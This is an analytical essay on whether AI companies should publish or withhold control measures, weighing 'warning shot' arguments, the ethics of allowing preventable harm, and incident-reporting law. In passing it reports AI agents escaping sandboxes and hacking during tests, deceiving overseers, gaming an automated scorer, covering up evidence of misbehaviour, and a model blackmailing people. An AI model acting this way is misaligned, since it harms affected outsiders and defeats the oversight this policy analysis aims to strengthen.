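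Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the compromise usually works for software. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates distribute the fix. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it helps them less than it helps defenders.

Publishing research on security flaws works badly where the flaws are expensive to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

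Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't just stop recognising one another by voice.

That reason applies much less to control measures, whose flaws are closer to software flaws than to faked voices in two respects. A company can repair a flaw in a safeguard in its own systems without changing anybody's habits. And because only a few companies run the most capable models, a private warning could reach nearly all of them.

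Repairs may take much longer than a month, though, since OpenAI needed several months to repair its safeguards after July 2026. Researchers could allow more time but set a final date, so that a slow company couldn't block publication indefinitely. Extra time wouldn't help with a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't repair the copies other people are running.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By the same reasoning, a company that would like its rivals to share their safeguards has a weak excuse for keeping its own secret.

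### Who checks the safeguards

Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", apart from the danger of revealing too much other information. Stenseke's first argument counts directly against "unambiguously", but Bostrom's reasons are still strong. A developer gets plenty of feedback about whether its AI is capable, because the AI either does the task or fails. The developer gets much less feedback about whether the AI is safe, so wishful thinking can more easily distort its view of safety. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's blind spots, and they may care relatively more about safety because they don't earn anything from the product.

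The events of 2026 support Bostrom's point about wishful thinking. OpenAI restarted training believing that its models could not reach the internet, and Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was too favorable to its models. But an outsider probably couldn't have discovered that OpenAI's network restrictions didn't work just by reading about them, without access to the systems themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants outsiders to have much more of that access. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build AGI will try to hide it, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether the system is trustworthy. He guessed that the public was already hearing about new capabilities three to nine months after they first existed.

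Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make companies and countries race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that secrecy tends to keep information from everyone except foreign spies. For example, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their safety cases and let employees criticise them in public without permission. A company would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secure. He expects this to put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into examining the models and the safety cases. A company could do most of this without publishing the working details of any safeguard,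 although critics can't do much with a safety case that leaves out every detail.

Companies have since moved a little in this direction, though they are still a long way from involving ten thousand researchers. Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover when the assessors may publish, and include a "responsible disclosure" period like the one in computer security.

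### What governments and the public need to know

Governments can't require a safeguard that their officials have never heard of. Kingdon found that a crisis changes policy mainly when somebody has a proposal ready, so keeping control methods secret would waste some of the warnings that Kulveit hopes for. The Kill Switch Act probably came so quickly partly because everyone understands what an off switch is for. Even someone who wants companies to delay installing a measure therefore has a reason to publish it. But publishing it may also end the delay, because companies could then install it and governments could require it.

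Publication can build public trust, but it can also hurt the company that publishes. Another commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that when Anthropic reported its model Claude blackmailing people, many news articles vilified Claude. The commenter thought Anthropic was suffering for being the only company to publish such research. If readers assume that only the company reporting a problem has it, its rivals will learn not to report their own problems.

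In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country gains more from openness than from secrecy in the long run, even when it is competing with enemies. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* quotes his definition of openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". By that standard, people need to know that a model escaped, what harm it did and whether the safeguards worked. They seldom need to know how a safeguard is set up, so a company can keep its methods secret and still report its incidents. A full account of an escape would reveal the flaw that allowed it, but the company can leave out that detail until it has fixed the flaw.

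Secret information about danger also tends to leak. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Such leaks are better than the total secrecy Kokotajlo feared, but they alarm people without giving them the records they would need to judge the danger.

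### Publishing part of it

A company can announce that a control measure exists and how well it works, while keeping the other details secret.

| What the company publishes | What outsiders can do with it | What an AI or a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| That the measure exists | Ask why other companies lack it, or write it into law | Little, since a capable AI would expect safeguards |
| What it costs to run | Judge whether rivals could afford it | Almost nothing |
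| How well it works in tests | Compare companies and set a minimum standard | Perhaps that it is weak |
| Its general design | Build their own version and look for mistakes | Where to start looking for a way around it |
| The working code and settings | Copy it and test it directly | Nearly everything |

OpenAI has already published information of the first three kinds. It has said how quickly Control Room can stop a model's output and how much computing power its expanded monitoring needs. A legislator could use the stopping time to set a standard, and a rival could use the computing figure to plan a budget. Neither figure would be much help to an AI trying to escape.

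Outsiders have to take such figures on trust. Assessors working inside the company could check them and publish a verdict without the details. They could also check what a company has removed from a document. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of Anthropic's risk report from August. An assessor who has seen the full text could tell readers whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company, which they can't judge from the redacted version.

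A performance figure for a control measure should state the test date and the model tested, because an old figure could make people feel safer than they are, as a levee can.

Partial publication also makes it harder to hold a measure in reserve. If a company announces that a safeguard works well and then leaves it switched off, customers, employees and regulators will ask why. To avoid the question, the company has to keep the safeguard secret, and then outsiders can't check whether it would work when needed.

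## Is it acceptable to let a preventable incident happen?

If a company left a working safeguard switched off in the hope that an incident would serve as a warning, it would owe an explanation to whoever the incident harmed. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to be harmed so that others could learn about AI. Most of Kulveit's critics asked whether he was right about the risks, but one asked whether it would be decent to act on his argument.

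### The exchange under Kulveit's post

This commenter wrote that it seemed "naïvely evil to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe". They conceded that stopping a catastrophe could also be evil if it made extinction more likely. But they distrusted plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes and working around them, partly because such plans make it easy to fool yourself.

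Kulveit answered that he was not advocating that anyone deliberately create warning shots. The commenter replied that he was advocating not averting them.

Both descriptions are fair, but they concern different situations. Kulveit was mainly writing about whether control research is worth doing, while the commenter was imagining someone who sees the harm coming and could stop it. People in this debate tend to treat four different acts as one, though each deserves a separate judgment.

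| Act | Example | Who suffers, and did they agree? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing an incident | Staff tell a model to attack a bank | The bank and its customers, who did not agree | Whoever gave the order |
| Removing a safeguard | Staff turn off a working monitor | Outsiders, some of whom may have relied on it | Whoever turned it off |
| Leaving an available safeguard uninstalled | A finished isolation system stays unused | Outsiders, who probably don't know it exists | The company, which also built and runs the AI |
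| Choosing not to research safeguards | A researcher works on alignment instead | Nobody anyone could name in advance | Many people, each to a small degree |

### Doing harm and allowing it

Nobody in this dispute defends causing an incident. The other three acts look more defensible because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Philippa Foot held that someone does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping one going. Someone allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to step in. In her view, allowing harm is easier to justify because people's right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than their right to be helped.

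Other philosophers doubt that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm. If a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to have killed the jumper. Jeff McMahan argues that withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself, and it either needs your continuing effort or has not yet started to work. By that standard, a company that turns off its own monitor, which needs computing power to keep running, allows the harm that follows, but a company that opens a sealed sandbox that was containing an AI without further effort from the company does the harm.

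Leaving a finished safeguard uninstalled is harder to excuse as a mere failure to step in when the company built the AI system and set it running, because Foot's scheme is most lenient toward bystanders. Warren Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. Quinn thought the passenger kills that person. A company that lets its AI agent continue because it wants the resulting incident is in much the same position.

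An even closer example from the same literature is a woman who has poisoned a teapot that one person will drink from this afternoon unless she warns him. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks that if she must choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, she has to warn him. She owes him more than a passer-by would because she set the harm in motion. An AI company is less guilty than a poisoner because it didn't set out to hurt anyone, but to justify allowing an incident, it too should have to show more than that the incident would do somewhat more good than harm.

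An outside researcher who chooses to work on alignment rather than control owes much less, because they didn't build the AI and are still trying to help. That choice doesn't seem to wrong anyone, and Kulveit's post is mostly about it.

### Wanting the harm to happen

Two companies might choose not to install the same safeguard, one to save money and the other to let an incident happen as a warning. If nothing goes wrong, the first company is relieved, but the second didn't get the incident it wanted.

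Philosophers disagree about how much the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Quinn replied that doing harm is generally harder to justify than allowing it, but that the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. On both views, a company that wants the incident to happen gets little credit for not having caused it.

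Letting a preventable incident happen so that it serves as a warning may also wrong the victims by using them. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that some harmful choices are especially hard to justify because they presume that the victim is "available for one's purposes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that he meant cases where someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves a purpose. A company that merely fails to protect people may not be involving them in that sense. Still, its plan depends on there being victims, because an incident that affected nobody would hardly alarm anyone.

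In the notorious Tuskegee study, American medical researchers let syphilis run its course in 399 men to learn from it. They hadn't infected the men, and no good treatment existed when the study began. But penicillin was standard by 1947, and the researchers kept it from the men until 1972, even stopping them from joining treatment campaigns that reached their county. By the end, according to Science-Based Medicine, 28 men had died of syphilis and 100 of related complications, 40 wives had caught it, and 19 children had been born with it.

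The comparison is unfair to Kulveit, who wants to prevent a catastrophe and does not propose deceiving patients. It is more relevant to a company that holds a finished safeguard in reserve. The researchers' conduct became much worse once a remedy existed and they withheld it, and the harm spread to people outside the study.

### Could the plan survive being made public?

Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that passing this test doesn't make a principle right. For example, a company could announce that it skips expensive safeguards, but the announcement wouldn't make the policy any better.

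Suppose instead that a company announced it was leaving a safeguard off so that an incident would frighten Congress. The announcement would ruin the plan, because customers would leave, regulators would order the company to install the safeguard, and people would blame the company rather than AI when the incident came.

That alone doesn't prove the plan wrong. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, yet the raid may be just. But police can say openly that they carry out surprise raids, and most people will approve. It is much harder to imagine people approving a general policy of letting companies expose them to harm for its educational value. The police also hide the date from criminals, while the company would hide its plan from the people it hoped to protect.

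Kulveit published his own argument, and its claim that control research may be a poor use of effort is no weaker for being public.

Some consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject the test. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defending the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching and for justifying ourselves to others.

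Even if Sidgwick was right, this plan would be hard to keep secret. Many employees would know that the safeguard existed, and AI companies leak. Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that it is hard to make convincing use of an accident you did nothing to prevent. Some campaigners could let harm happen while others build support for a ban, but the paper leaves open whether they could keep this hidden.

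*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, gives a plainer version of the test, which is to imagine telling people that you knew they were in danger but thought they were too stupid to understand it until you had let some of them die.

### Why not release the models?

Greenblatt tested Kulveit's consistency by asking whether he favoured releasing the weights of artificial general intelligence, so that anyone could download and run it. Greenblatt used the term for systems that can acquire money and power by themselves and automate whole fields of research. He argued that if an escaped AI would be a useful warning, an open release should be even better, since outsiders could also study the model.

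Greenblatt thought someone could coherently accept letting a preventable incident happen, but he didn't accept it himself. He expected such an incident to kill a great many people and to make slowing down nearly impossible, because everyone would have an AI able to do AI research. Kulveit could say that he values only the odd behaviour of much weaker systems, but Greenblatt replied that preventing escapes by the stronger ones would then look pretty useful.

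Greenblatt's view of less powerful models is close to the argument he was testing. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, he considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because outside researchers could do more safety work and the public would become more aware of AI.

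He declines to campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he also thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. He thinks a company that went ahead would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He would oppose releasing models that could speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without help. The benefits of such releases would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access.

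Greenblatt accepts that allowing preventable deaths might, on balance, make the world safer, but he doesn't think this entitles a company to make that choice for everyone else. That seems right, and it applies equally to holding a safeguard in reserve.

"The Control Paradox" calls weaker safeguards immoral, yet says it is better for a dangerous model to be released than kept inside a company. These positions could be reconciled if secrecy is the greater danger. But releasing a model known to be dangerous is closer to causing harm than failing to install a safeguard is, so anyone who thinks that failure is immoral needs a good reason to accept the release.

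### The case from consequences

The strongest defence of holding safeguards back rests on a comparison of expected deaths. Greenblatt puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On that estimate, 100,000 preventable deaths would be worth accepting if they reduced the danger by more than one part in 16,000. Cappelen and colleagues use the name "common decency" for their premise that you shouldn't do something you expect to make things worse. Someone who expects safeguards to make things worse can therefore present holding back as the decent choice.

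Their own example shows that this person must also believe the early incident would make later ones less likely. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save it. That changes if losing the village would put the town and city on guard. If this reduced the chance of each later attack by half a percentage point, it would save 2,150 lives in expectation, slightly more than the 2,000 lost.

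A tiny expected benefit is therefore enough to justify allowing an incident, but a tiny expected harm is enough to rule it out. Suppose a company thinks an incident has a 55% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and a 45% chance of raising it by as much. With 8 billion people alive, allowing the incident saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the percentages are reversed, allowing it leads to 800,000 more deaths in expectation. An incident could easily raise the risk, for example by producing rules that slow careful companies more than reckless ones, and nobody can tell 55% from 45% on a question like this. The company also has a financial reason to favor the first estimate, because leaving the safeguard out would save it money.

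Sterri and Skjelbred examine a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to allow AI accidents and use them to win a ban on advanced AI research. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They note that other movements have faced the same dilemma. Some socialists worried that reforms would pacify workers, and some opponents of animal farming worry that kinder farms will prolong it. Their alternative is to let rapid automation anger workers into demanding a ban. They admit that this is also ethically dubious, but think it is less so because society already accepts automation as a legitimate way to harm people's interests.

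Accepting deaths is also harder to justify if people could be persuaded without them. *Warning shots* argues that they could be, because AI threatens politicians' own lives, and governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. One reader objected that most people change their minds only after a visceral experience, but said it need not be real, and suggested vivid scenarios, films and a video game. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it "callous" to hope for disasters, and recommends convincing people with existing evidence.

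### A bank outage tomorrow

Suppose an AI company's agent is doing maintenance for a large bank. Tonight the company's staff discover that the agent has found a forbidden shortcut and will take down payments for three million customers for a day tomorrow. Some customers will miss their rent, and a few may be unable to buy medicine. The staff can halt the agent now. The outage would be a very effective warning because it would be sudden, obvious and clearly the fault of an AI.

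Nearly everyone would stop the outage. Greenblatt could easily explain why, since he thinks a caught attempt provides most of the evidence that a successful one would. Kulveit's writing doesn't commit him to letting the outage happen, but his argument implies that stopping it has a hidden downside. He could say that deciding what to research is different, because a researcher doesn't know that any bank will fail and has other useful things to do.

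That reply works for the researcher but much less well for a company that has a finished safeguard it hasn't installed. The company doesn't know which bank will suffer, or when, but otherwise it is in nearly the same position as the staff tonight. It owns the AI, has the remedy ready, and is waiting for harm to reach people who haven't agreed to it. The outage would be just as harmful to those people, even though not knowing who they are makes the decision feel easier.

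A strict consequentialist might still let the outage happen. But a company that wanted to warn the world could halt the agent and publish everything, including what the outage would have done. In the earlier model, that raises the chance of disclosure from 0.3 to 1, so early deployment becomes worthwhile once control directly removes 5.3% of the risk, instead of 8.6%. Holding back would still have some advantage, because the model assumes that governments respond less to caught attempts than to actual incidents.

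The answer could change if the company were certain that one day without payments would prevent a catastrophe. Most people would then accept the outage, and so would most philosophers who think doing harm is worse than allowing it. These philosophers think a doctor may take one patient off a respirator to save five others who need it. But the doctor knows the respirator will work. The company would be relying on journalists to explain the outage correctly, on Congress to pass a good law, and on nobody finding the record showing that its staff had known the night before.

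## Can control measures be deployed without hiding the warnings?

A safeguard can prevent harm and still provide a warning only if it leaves evidence of what it stopped and people outside the company see that evidence. For example, a company that stops an agent from taking down a bank, then publishes what the agent was about to do, seems to get both the protection and the warning. If companies reliably did this, there would be little reason to hold control measures in reserve.

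### Blocking an act and recording it

Some control measures, such as a sealed sandbox or a missing permission, block an action. Others detect it by keeping records and searching those records for signs of trouble. Many do both, such as a monitor that alerts staff in time to halt the agent.

Blocking an action can hide a warning completely. If an agent tries something forbidden, is blocked and goes back to its task, the company has nothing to publish unless something recorded the attempt. Detection after the fact avoids this problem, which is probably why Kulveit was more hopeful about it in the discussion under *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. Once the act has happened, the company can't say that its safety systems prevented it, and there may be a victim who would contradict a bland statement.

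Waiting until after an AI acts to catch it is acceptable only if someone can undo the damage. In Greenblatt's example of sabotaged work, finding the sabotage late is much like catching the attempt if the company can throw the work away and redo it. A bank outage or an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere can't be undone this way, so control measures need to block these actions and record the attempts. Recording blocked attempts takes fairly little effort, though reviewing the records takes computing power and staff.

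Companies would need the records even if they cared only about security, because some blocks will fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the July break-in.

Records have weaknesses too. According to METR's *Updates*, the group argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security equipment. That month it also published results from a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

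Even an accurate record may not show why an AI did something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The record therefore has to be detailed enough for an investigator to tell a scheming model from a confused one.

### What the law makes companies report

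California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
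- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

New York now uses the same list. Amendments signed in March brought its RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which critics usually quote, applies to only one kind of incident. The July break-in injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could have covered it. That rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking. OpenAI could reply that its agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, and that they came nowhere near causing a catastrophe.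 Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". That seems about right, except possibly for incidents involving deception.

Both states had considered broader rules. Before the amendments, New York's law covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to that state's bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Legislators in both states thus removed many near misses from the rules. Near misses matter most to the dispute about control, because they are what accidents become when a safeguard works.

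The public will learn even less than the officials, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws (for New York, see Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California will give its legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Some secrecy is sensible because a report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, but California's exemption doesn't end when the company fixes the flaw. New York's new oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

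The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for a first report on them within five days. The July break-in probably counts, although these duties apply to models on the European market and an unreleased model did most of the damage. The reports go to officials, so they too warn governments rather than the public.

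The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a list similar to California's but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, takes this to mean that a company would have to report any escape from a sandbox within 72 hours. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill does not exclude tests from its definition of lost control.

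| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Would it cover the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | In force; the code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the code | Probably |
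| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | 72 hours | Yes, if an escape counts as loss of control |

The three American rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not have to report anything under them.

### How pilots report near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

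The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, call the person if anything is unclear, and remove details that could identify whoever sent it. They alert the FAA or an airport to urgent hazards and add many accounts to a public database. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations aren't protected.

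NASA has received roughly two million reports, and several other countries have copied the reporting scheme. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed, and nobody can say how many lives the reports saved.

Kulveit also mentioned aviation but drew a less hopeful lesson, that it took deaths to make governments act even when people already knew about the underlying problems. The history of the NASA scheme supports him, since the FAA set it up only after the crash. So does the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Nobody had acted adequately on the information already available about aircraft flying too close together there. Investigators found that over roughly the previous three years, airliners and helicopters near the airport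 had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times.

A similar scheme for AI would have several problems:

- **Anonymity.** There are thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI companies. An account of an escape by a powerful unreleased model would practically name its developer.
- **Deliberate choices.** NASA's scheme protects honest mistakes. A company that runs a test without full monitoring to meet a release date has made a decision.
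- **Changing technology.** A warning about a mountain stays useful for decades, while a lesson about one AI model may not apply to its successor.
- **Purpose.** Near-miss reports help people fix hazards quietly. In AI, the quiet fix is usually a stronger safeguard, so a confidential scheme could improve containment while leaving the public as unaware as Kulveit fears.

The scheme might suit employees better than companies. Someone on OpenAI's night shift could report a dismissed alert to a neutral body without first persuading a manager. California protects some employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee worried about another break-in the size of July's might not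 qualify.

### Letting outsiders investigate

A company that reports an incident still decides how to explain it, unless someone else can examine the evidence. Soon after the July break-in, METR asked companies to log misconduct by their agents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of their training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would work.

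To answer such questions, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR admits that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower account of the basic facts first.

The outside investigation of the July break-in fell well short of this. The investigators couldn't run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had so many records and so little time that they relied heavily on analysis by OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. At least one of these analyses failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

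Common Dreams reports a proposal for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Plane crashes are hard to miss, but investigators would learn of an attempt caught by control measures only if someone reported it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* recommends regular outside assessments across the industry, which could find incidents that a company had missed or not disclosed. If companies followed Redwood Research's advice to disclose serious evidence of scheming and halt the model's use, investigators would at least know where to start looking.

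### Preparing for an ambiguous event

An incident may hold the public's attention for only a few weeks, so people who want it to change policy have to do much of the work beforehand. METR published its proposal for outside investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. The same day, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September, two weeks after Congress had almost given up on passing a law before the elections.

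Before the next incident, legislators could draft a reporting rule that covers internal tests and near misses. Companies could sign confidentiality agreements with investigators so that work can begin within days. Officials could also rehearse their response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to respond quickly to a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could already do.

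They would also need to agree on what counts as loss of control. The definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice cover different outcomes. Without a shared definition, one expert may call an incident a loss of control while another calls it a software fault, and a politician who would rather do nothing can quote the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels are one attempt to settle this in advance. Company leaders could help by saying more specifically what would persuade them. Amodei, for example, has said he might support much stronger regulation given stronger evidence of imminent danger, and he could say which kinds of attempt, if caught, would be enough.

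People who have spent a year preparing to explain the first takeover attempt may be so eager to find one that they see it in a badly configured test. They should therefore write down beforehand what would convince them that an incident had an innocent explanation.

### The model with full disclosure

The table gives the earlier model's threshold, which is the share of the risk that control must remove directly for early deployment to be worthwhile. It varies only the chance that a company discloses a caught attempt (d) and the chance that a disclosed attempt brings effective policy (v). The chance that a public incident brings effective policy (w) stays at 0.4.

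| Chance of disclosure (d) | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.3% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.6 | 8.6% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0% |

Full disclosure lowers the threshold from 8.6% to 5.3%, and the threshold reaches zero only if disclosed attempts are also as persuasive as public incidents. Because the chance of disclosure (d) and the persuasiveness of disclosed attempts (v) appear only as a product, doubling either has the same effect.

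Disclosure alone would do little to change the mind of someone with Kulveit's outlook. With the values chosen earlier to fit his view, raising d from 0.1 to 1 lowers the threshold only from 57% to 54%, because he expects even a fully disclosed attempt to have little effect.

The model has so far assumed that control catches an attempt only when there would otherwise have been a public incident. Greenblatt thinks control also catches acts that nobody would have noticed, and a block that keeps no records may catch nothing that a company could publish. Let q be the chance that control produces at least one caught attempt worth disclosing. The threshold becomes

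c = r(pw − qdv) / (1 − qdvr).

With full disclosure and the other original values, a q of 0.5 gives a threshold of 5.3%, as before. Good monitoring that raised q to 0.9 would lower the threshold to 1.1%. With silent blocks, q is zero and the threshold is 10%, however honest the company is. So a company that wants to deploy early without losing warnings should spend money on good records as well as promise to publish. These figures probably overstate the benefit of monitoring, since the extra attempts it finds may be less dramatic than the ones that would have become public.

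### Legal risk, fatigue and harm that never happened

Prosecutors and plaintiffs can use a detailed report of a near-disaster as evidence. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes business professor Timothy Laseter, who thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they expect reports to trigger punishment or unnecessary shutdowns. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggests learning from product recalls, which also involve defects that customers and regulators can't see for themselves. Companies need a reason to come forward and should face real consequences if they don't.

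A sensible version for AI would be lenient with companies that promptly report attempts they caught and punish concealment much more heavily. It shouldn't protect a company from claims by outsiders who were harmed. Current penalties look weak. California can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated violation, while both laws reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

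A duty to report warning signs gives companies a reason not to look for them, because better monitoring would make a company's record look worse. Any duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor, which would mean deploying at least one kind of control measure early.

Public fatigue may be harder to deal with. Few people outside the field noticed the 44 incidents in METR's first assessment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports Greenblatt's warning that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", because companies feel less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. But if every company published every incident in full, most readers would soon stop reading. Companies could publish regular counts and save the long accounts for the few worst cases. The counts should include the number of runs searched, because without a rate nobody could tell whether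 a rise in incidents came from worse behaviour or from more use. Anthropic's first search, for example, found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs.

The hardest problem is convincing people of a danger by pointing to a harm that never happened. People tend to relax after a near miss unless someone shows them how close they came to harm. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

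AI companies can copy the model, put it in a sealed simulation of its surroundings, remove the safeguard that stopped it and watch what it does next, which the people who repaired that software mostly couldn't do. In the bank example, a company could show payments failing in a simulated bank and count the customers who would have gone without money. Anthropic's re-runs of its own break-ins show that this kind of test is practical, although a capable model might notice the simulation and behave better. Outsiders should run the demonstration, because many viewers would see a company's own demonstration of the disaster it prevented as advertising.
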